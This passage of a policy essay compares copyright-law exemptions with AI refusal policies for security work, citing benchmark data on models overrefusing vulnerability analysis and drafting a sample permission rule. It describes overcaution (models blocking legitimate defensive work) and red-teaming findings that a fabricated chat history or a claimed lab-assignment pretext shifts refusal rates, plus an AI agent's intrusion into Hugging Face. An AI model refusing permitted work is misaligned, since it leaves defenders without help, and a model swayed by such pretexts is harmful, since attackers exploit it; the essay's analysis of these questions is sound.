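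However, the quick check should rest on tests of the new model, not on a statement that nothing has changed. A petitioner can honestly swear that she knows of no new facts about tractor repair, but a product manager who hasn't tested the new model doesn't know what it can do with a permission written for the old one.

Incidents should trigger a review at any time, since a company can't wait for its next release if criminals are using a permission to attack hospitals. But an attack makes the news, while a hospital administrator who can't test her patch after a refusal usually goes unnoticed. If only misuse triggers reviews, they will tend to end in tighter rules. A company should therefore also review a rule when it upholds several appeals against refusals, or when refusals of a type of request suddenly rise.

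The Copyright Office doesn't let opponents of a renewal rely on speculation. The same rule would suit these reviews, except where a capability could kill large numbers of people. The Office can also decide that opponents' evidence undermines only part of an exemption. An AI company that learns of one attack on an infusion pump could likewise suspend help with pumps while it investigates, and continue to help with dishwashers.

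For most permissions, a company should combine a quick check at each release, reviews after incidents, and a review on a fixed date, perhaps once a year, to catch anything the other two miss. It must also decide what happens if nobody acts by that date. Under section 1201 the exemption ends, which is how disabled players lost theirs. An ordinary AI permission should continue until someone finds a reason to end it, but a permission for dangerous biology should lapse, because the company shouldn't keep giving that kind of help when nobody has checked whether it is still safe.

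Refusals also go out of date. Congress put an expiry date on exemptions but not on the ban, so only users, not owners, must keep proving their case. An AI company may have good reason to refuse to provide an exploit on the day a flaw becomes public. A year later, most people may have installed the patch and the exploit may be widely published, in which case the refusal mostly inconveniences defenders. A company that reviews only its permissions will not notice this change.

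### Who should do the work

In the copyright system, most of the people who do the work of renewing exemptions gain nothing financially from them. The government should take over that work for uncontested exemptions. The Copyright Office can publish one notice proposing to keep them all, which would take far less work than having dozens of groups each find a witness, fill in a form and watch for a deadline. Opponents should still pay for their own evidence, because they want a change and usually have a financial interest in it.

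The argument is stronger for AI companies. When an AI company releases a more capable model, it creates the need for a new review and earns money from the model. It also has the test results and the records of refusals. It should pay its own staff to review permissions, and pay outside experts when it needs advice on hospitals or laboratories. It shouldn't rely on nurses and security researchers to notice when a useful permission is about to expire and campaign to keep it.

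Users of a trusted access programme should still confirm facts about themselves, such as who employs them and whether they still have authority to test a system, because they are the first to know when these change. The company should remind them well before the deadline, and confirming should take only a few minutes. Users who miss the deadline should be able to regain access by confirming late, without a new application.

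## Designing an exemption for an AI refusal policy: a worked example

Suppose the hospital administrator asks an AI company to change one rule so that its model will help people analyse software flaws and will write code to test whether a flaw remains after a patch. Before publishing a new rule, the company has to decide whether people need this help, how much to give, who should get it, and when to reconsider.

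### The evidence of need

The best evidence comes from July 2026, when an AI agent broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Staff wanted a model to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 logged events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the commercial models they tried first blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (anyone can download and run it), and finished in hours. The story spread quickly, partly because a Chinese model had done work that American guardrails had blocked, as Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune.

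This account would pass most of the Register's test. The guardrails clearly caused the obstacle, and the people they stopped were victims of a crime in progress. It is less clear that the harm went beyond inconvenience, since Hugging Face had an alternative and even saw an advantage in it, because the attack data never left its own machines. The company also said the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. But a hospital with one administrator is unlikely to have a capable open model ready on a Saturday night.

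Individual complaints are weaker evidence, but they show a different problem. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a developer describes asking Claude Code for easy security improvements to a product he works on. It found a flaw that took one line to fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. KIberblick's *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (2026), an article on a German AI site, reports that the developer finished with an open-weight model and that his post got over 500 points on Hacker News. It also cautions that this is one person's experience and that he didn't name the Claude model.

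Neither case shows why anyone needs demonstration code as well as an explanation. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, explains in InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, that researchers can hardly tell whether a suspected flaw is dangerous unless they try to reproduce it. An attacker may be unable to reach the flaw, or it may appear only in a rare configuration.

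Systematic tests suggest that these are not isolated mistakes. In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 430 pieces of vulnerable software and asked each model to find the flaw, then demonstrate it, then exploit it. Five of the seven closed models refused every request for a demonstration, including 157 that security experts had rated lower-risk. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 helped with only 37.6 per cent of all the requests the researchers counted as safe. Since it refused all the demonstrations, it must have helped with about half of the requests to find a flaw in source code, a task Anthropic had opened to everyone with Opus 5 in July. Nearly all of its refusals were switches to the older Opus 5, so an ordinary user might still have got an answer from that model.

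A model's answer to a request can also depend on what came earlier in the conversation. In *Same Request, Different Boundary*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) put 150 real questions from a security forum to eight models. The models complied fully with the ambiguous ones 75.3 per cent of the time. Compliance fell to 57.8 per cent when the researchers inserted a fabricated history in which the assistant had already refused the question, and rose to 81 per cent when the history showed it accepting. On a mixed set of questions, compliance also fell when the request came after an explanation and a feasibility check, as it might from a careful person. An administrator who gets one mistaken refusal may therefore get more in the same conversation.

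The company would add a sample of its own refused conversations to this evidence. Even without that sample, the evidence is stronger than the record behind many DMCA exemptions, because it includes a named victim, a named obstacle and a measured refusal rate.

### How much help the class should include

"Analysing vulnerabilities" could mean anything from a paragraph of explanation to a working attack. Saebo and colleagues illustrate the range with a 2016 flaw in PHP, a language that runs many websites. In an analysis, a researcher explains that one function handles errors badly and may write data outside its allotted memory. A demonstration makes PHP crash, which proves the flaw is real. An exploit gives the attacker remote control of the server.

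Demonstrations are the hard part, because some are nearly harmless and others are nearly exploits. The researchers had security experts rate them by how much work an attacker would still have to do:

| Level | What the demonstration gives its user | In the proposed class? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proof that the flaw exists and that an input can reach it | Yes |
| 2 | A limited effect, such as a small overwrite of memory | Yes |
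| 3 | A strong, reusable means of attack, such as writing to any memory address | No |
| 4 | A working attack, or one that needs only trivial changes | No |

To test the levels, Saebo and colleagues gave two open-weight models a finished demonstration and asked them to turn it into an exploit. With a level 3 demonstration, the model MiMo succeeded on 18 of 24 tasks, compared with 11 without it. With a level 4 demonstration, DeepSeek's successes rose from 15 of 27 tasks to 26. Nine of the level 1 tasks came without an exploit test, so the researchers built one, and neither model succeeded on any of the nine. The samples are small, but the results support a boundary between levels 2 and 3.

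That boundary has a serious drawback, because it would exclude 273 of the benchmark's 430 demonstrations, or almost two-thirds. Those 273 were at level 3 or 4, because for many flaws the simplest proof is already an attack. If a website runs any command that a visitor types into a form, the only way to demonstrate the flaw is to type a command. For such flaws, the model can still help the administrator compare version numbers or read the patched code, but anyone who needs the attack itself would have to apply for the stricter kind of access that penetration testers get.

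The boundary is also unclear, since any two of the experts put a demonstration on the same side of it only 82 per cent of the time. A company that adopted the four levels as they stand would train its model on labels that its own reviewers dispute, so it should first collect the disputed cases and add them to its guidance as examples.

A bigger gap is that the benchmark contains only known flaws. Explaining a flaw that has a public name and a patch gives an attacker little help, but finding a new one in a program that millions of people use could help him a great deal, even before anyone writes attack code. Anthropic has accepted that risk for source code, which is reasonable for now because the benefit to people who maintain software is large. Finding new flaws is also the part of the class most likely to become dangerous as models improve.

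The Register of Copyrights may narrow a class of works "by reference to the use or user", in the words of the 2024 rule in the Federal Register. Here the company can narrow the exemption by what the model's answer contains, which is more reliable than narrowing by use or user.

### Answer, vet or refuse

The earlier comparison between answering everybody and refusing everybody can be rearranged as a threshold for *p*, the chance of misuse. With *B* as the benefit of a legitimate answer and *H* as the harm of a misused one, answering is worthwhile when

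*p* < *B* / (*B* + *H*)

Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 people ask for demonstration code, and 1 per cent of them are malicious. Let *B* be 1 and *H* be 200. The threshold is then 1/201, or about 0.5 per cent, so the company shouldn't answer everybody. But it could vet people first, with a process that passes 80 per cent of legitimate users and 5 per cent of malicious ones.

| Policy | Legitimate answers | Misused answers | Net benefit, *H* = 200 | Net benefit, *H* = 2,000 |
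|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everybody | 9,900 | 100 | −10,100 | −190,100 |
| Refuse everybody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vet, then answer | 7,920 | 5 | 6,920 | −2,080 |

Vetting works when *H* is 200 because it cuts the malicious share from 1 per cent to about 0.06 per cent, well under the threshold. If a misused answer does ten times as much harm, the threshold falls to 0.05 per cent. Even the vetted group is slightly over that, so no exemption is justified with vetting of this quality. The break-even value of *H* is 1,584.

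Doctors face a similar choice when they can treat a patient, do nothing, or order a test first. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) showed that a test is worth doing only when the probability of disease lies between two thresholds. Below the lower threshold the doctor should neither test nor treat, and above the upper one she should treat without testing. Vetting likewise beats both alternatives only when the share of malicious requests falls within a certain range. Ignoring the cost of the checks, that range is roughly 0.1 to 7.4 per cent when *H* is 200, and 0.01 to 0.8 per cent when *H* is 2,000.

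So some help needs no vetting. If a misused explanation of a known flaw does only ten times as much harm as a legitimate one does good, answering everybody yields a net benefit of 8,900 and vetting yields 7,870, because vetting blocks more good than it prevents harm.

The assumption that 80 per cent of legitimate users get through is optimistic, since many won't apply. A tedious application process could make the exemption do more harm than good. If only a tenth of legitimate users end up with access, while the same five attackers do, the benefit at *H* = 200 is 990 and the harm is 1,000.

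### How uncertain the harm is

Nobody knows *H* to within a factor of two. To estimate it, a company would have to multiply several uncertain quantities, such as the chance that the user goes through with an attack, how much the answer improves his odds, how many systems he hits and what each victim loses. Suppose staff could be wrong by a factor of three about each of these four. The estimate would be off by a factor of 81 if all the errors pointed the same way, and by perhaps a factor of nine if they were independent and partly cancelled. With an error of nine, the true value behind an estimate of 200 could be 22, where answering everybody does almost as well as vetting, or 1,800, where the company should refuse everybody.

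*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) is a serious attempt to do better. It presents nine models of different kinds of cyberattack, each broken into steps. Human experts, and language models simulating experts, estimated how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. The report concedes that its estimates "carry significant uncertainty" but argues that publishing numbers lets experts see exactly where they disagree. That is a good reason for a company to publish its own estimate, even a poor one, because critics can challenge a figure for the number of systems hit much more easily than the word "unacceptable".

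The company should also count only the harm its refusal would prevent. If an attacker can get the same code elsewhere, refusing him achieves little, and there's evidence that he can. The three open-weight models that Saebo and colleagues tested almost never refused, and they succeeded on 59 to 64 per cent of the risky tasks whose results the researchers could check. But those tasks all involved known flaws, many from a public library of exploits, so the result doesn't establish that open models are as good at finding new ones.

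Suppose *H* is 2,000, but half of the attackers would get equivalent help from another model. The effective harm drops to 1,000, and the vetted exemption's total rises from −2,080 to 2,920. Legitimate users can download the same models, though. If half of them would also manage without the company's help, the benefit halves as well, and the total falls to −1,040. Help available elsewhere favours an exemption only when attackers can use it more easily than legitimate users can.

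Campbell and colleagues think attackers can switch models more easily than defenders, because attackers can use any tool they like, while defenders work inside organisations that rely on mainstream models. That's plausible for a hospital, but less so for Hugging Face or the developer with the one-line fix, who both switched without much trouble. If half of the attackers but only a fifth of the legitimate users have a good alternative, the exemption is worth 1,336. The company could survey its users to find out how many have one.

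The company would therefore be unwise to base its decision on a precise value of *H*. It can control the harm better than it can estimate it, because it can exclude from the class the kinds of code for which a misused answer would be disastrous.

### The draft rule

A published rule could look like the one below. The clauses marked "DMCA" are based on the exemption for good-faith security research, and the review date is adapted from the three-year expiry of DMCA exemptions.

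1. Anyone may use the model to find, explain and fix flaws in source code, and to interpret traces of an attack.
2. Verified users may also have it examine compiled programs and write the least code that shows a flaw exists.
3. They must have acquired the system lawfully or have authorisation from its owner or operator. (DMCA)
4. They must test in an environment designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public. (DMCA)
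5. This rule permits no code that takes control of a system, spreads or hides itself.
6. It is no defence to liability under other laws. (DMCA)
7. The company gives reasons for refusing or withdrawing verification, and an outside reviewer can reverse the decision.
8. The company reviews this rule with each new model, after serious misuse, and by 1 December 2027. (DMCA, adapted) If it misses that date, the rule continues.

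Clause 1 would have covered Hugging Face's log analysis and the developer's one-line fix. In both cases, the user already had the dangerous material or flawed code and wanted to understand or repair it.

Clause 6 follows the wording the Librarian adopted in 2021. *Section 1201 Security Research Exemption*, a page from TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, reproduces the 2018 text, which covered only research that "does not violate any applicable law". Developers had reason to want that condition removed because copyright owners had sometimes used the hacking statute against activity they disliked, according to GitHub's *The Copyright Office expands your security research rights* (2021).

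Anthropic's current usage policy includes the older kind of condition, permitting security research "provided the activity complies with applicable law". A company has better reason for this than the Librarian did, since it doesn't want to assist in a crime. But the administrator can't be expected to work out the scope of the hacking statute before she tests her server, and the model can't work it out for her. Under the draft, she is still answerable to the law, but her access doesn't depend on a correct reading of it.

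The draft omits the DMCA conditions on sole purpose and on the use of findings because a model can't observe either. It also ignores what users say about themselves in the chat. In a smaller test of 50 tasks, Saebo and colleagues told some models that the request was for a lab assignment. Opus 5.5 helped with 37 per cent of safe requests, down from 53.4 per cent, and GPT-5.6 Terra refused 20.8 per cent of risky ones, down from 54.5 per cent. The added claim made Opus less useful to honest users and made Terra easier for attackers to misuse. The policy should therefore verify users through their accounts, as existing vetting schemes already do.

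The company would still have to build the rule into its filters. In the main benchmark, the companies' filters and automatic switches to older models accounted for 5,586 of the 5,614 refusals by closed models, so users would hardly notice a change to the model's training alone. The company could catch this problem before publication by running a matched-request test on the whole system, which should include long conversations as well as single questions.

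Staff should attach a page of reasons to the rule, stating what evidence they relied on, why they stopped at level 2, what value of *H* they assumed and what would change their minds. The page would also be useful for training, because Askell and colleagues want Claude to understand, and ideally agree with, the reasons behind its constraints. A model trained on those reasons can use them when the rule's clauses don't clearly cover a request.

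### Permission and ability

The biggest weakness in the comparison with section 1201 is that an exemption removes liability for something people can already do, while an AI refusal withholds the ability itself. A researcher with the right tools can break the lock on an insulin pump whether or not the Librarian approves, and some did so for years before they had an exemption. Someone willing to take the risk can't ignore a mistaken AI refusal in the same way, and a mistaken permission gives an attacker a capability he may have lacked.

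In practice, the law and a model's refusal are more alike than this suggests. Most owners of smart TVs can't write their own jailbreaking program, and the bans on supplying tools keep them from getting one, so the law, like a refusal, leaves them unable to jailbreak their TVs. People refused by one model can also often turn to another. The difference is real mainly for the strongest models, which can do things that nothing freely available can.

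A company can't learn how useful an answer would be from requests it has never answered, whereas supporters of copyright exemptions can often point to the same activity under an older exemption or on a device with no lock. The company should therefore run a pilot, giving the new help to a few hundred verified users for three months and recording what they fix with it. It should also test the best open-weight models on the same tasks at every review. When those models perform as well as its own, help that now requires verification can move into clause 1.

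### Deciding beforehand

Users of a DMCA exemption judge their own eligibility, and a court considers it only if a copyright owner sues. An AI company has to decide whether a user qualifies before its model answers, and its mistaken refusals deny help to people who have done nothing wrong.

An early decision tells a verified user where she stands before she starts, whereas a security researcher learns only in court whether her purpose was "solely" research. Deciding early also suits harms that no lawsuit could undo. But some users don't have time to wait for a decision. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, was over in a weekend. Anthropic aims to decide applications for its basic cybersecurity tier within two days and for its offensive testing tier within two weeks, and reports that the latter currently take longer.

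The company can let users judge their own eligibility, as the DMCA does, more than it might expect. Under the draft, everyone does this for clause 1. For clause 2, verification establishes who a user is, and she then attests that each system is hers to test, much as petitioners for renewal of a DMCA exemption sign a declaration. The company can check that attestation later if something looks wrong. This takes far less work than approving each test in advance, and the company already knows the identity of any user who lies.

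Linking names to requests also creates risks. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes building user verification into a model's safety decisions, so that the answer to a question can depend on who asks it. The paper acknowledges that this could expose users to surveillance and leaks, and that relying on certificates would exclude researchers in countries where nobody issues them. A log of which hospital asked about which flaw would be very useful to a criminal. The company should store identities separately from conversations, and accept evidence of competence other than certificates.

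Verified accounts are also a target for theft, whereas a copyright exemption can't be stolen because it covers everyone who meets its terms. Anthropic requires even basic-tier organisations to replace their access keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will require phishing-resistant logins. These precautions are sensible, but each one makes a small hospital more likely to give up on verified access.

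### A private rule and the public

The Librarian's exemptions are public law. They bind even copyright owners who object to them, and a court can set them aside if the reasoning is bad. But an AI company's rule is a term in a contract that the company wrote and can change.

The five models that refused every demonstration came from the two companies whose closed models were in the test, so their customers could leave only for open-weight models, which put almost no restrictions on attackers. This weakens the argument that nobody has a right to a company's help. A locksmith may turn down a job without holding a hearing, but the customer can find another locksmith who will take it. A company that cares about misuse also has a selfish reason to treat honest users fairly, since the ones it drives away move to models whose use nobody monitors.

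*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes ways to give the public a part in decisions like this. Government agencies must invite comments on proposed rules but often get comments they can't use. The paper suggests that agencies publish AI-generated explanations with each proposal and offer an interface that helps ordinary people find the relevant parts of the record and put their concerns in terms the agency has to address. The failed exemption for recording sports streams had 230 supporters who didn't explain what they would record, and an interface that asked them might have saved it.

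An AI company could build such a tool more easily than most organizations, but it would also be harder to trust with it. If its model helps a nurse write a complaint about the model's refusals, small design choices could soften the complaint or steer her away from making it. The company should publish the draft rule and the reasons for it in plain text, so that people can comment on their own or with help from a rival's model.

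*The Right to AI* (2025) goes further, calling for local AI councils, public audits and a say for citizens in which risks are acceptable. It treats AI as a collective resource, partly because companies train models on data the public produced. A council of residents could reasonably decide how many hospitals a filter may block to prevent one attack, a question of values that engineers currently settle when they choose the filter's threshold. The council couldn't usefully decide whether a demonstration belongs at level 2 or level 3. Audits would help sooner. An outside auditor could read a random sample of refusals and report how many the published rule required.

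Publishing decisions would make the rule more predictable over time. In a podcast for the legal site Lawfare, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discussed whether a body of "case law" might develop around Claude's constitution. For the draft rule, the company could start by publishing short, anonymised accounts of disputed cases, such as whether an email from a supplier counts as authorisation. Reviewers would follow earlier decisions or explain why they had not. Attackers would read the accounts too, so the company should leave out details of how its filters work.

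The drawback of this process is delay. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), defenders have less and less time to prepare before attackers use AI on a large scale. The Copyright Office's sixteen months would be far too long. Thirty days of public comment on a new category of help would be enough, provided the company can restrict dangerous help immediately and take comments afterwards. The company should also write clause 7 into its contracts, because a promise of outside review means little if the company can withdraw it whenever a reviewer disagrees.

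### Harms of a different size

The worst plausible result of a bad copyright exemption is a lot of piracy, or perhaps an injury from a badly repaired machine. If an AI model wrote attack code for the wrong person, that person could shut down many hospitals at once, and someone who got its help with a biological virus could cause far more harm.

The Section 1201 dispute over medical device repair involved danger to life. But the Register could rely on the Food and Drug Administration to judge the risk, and other laws still governed the repairers. An AI company has no comparable agency checking what people do with its answers.

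The formula can account for rare disasters if staff use the average harm rather than the most likely harm. Suppose they are 90 per cent sure that *H* is 200, but think there's a 10 per cent chance that it is 20,000. That small chance raises the average to 2,180, so the vetted exemption comes out at −2,980, even though it would probably do good.

This is the main reason for clause 5, which applies to verified users as well as everyone else. Code that takes over a machine or spreads by itself can turn one misused answer into thousands of victims. If the company excludes such code, the 20,000 case becomes much less likely, and the rest of the rule can be permissive. A company that wants to permit it for professional testers should write a separate rule that requires stronger proof and expires if nobody reviews it in time.

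The template shouldn't be used for dangerous biology. Suppose a misused answer did a million times as much harm as a legitimate one did good. The 7,920 legitimate answers in the example would then justify an exemption only if vetting let through fewer than one in about 12,600 attackers. No company could show that its vetting was that good, because it would never catch enough attackers to measure the rate.
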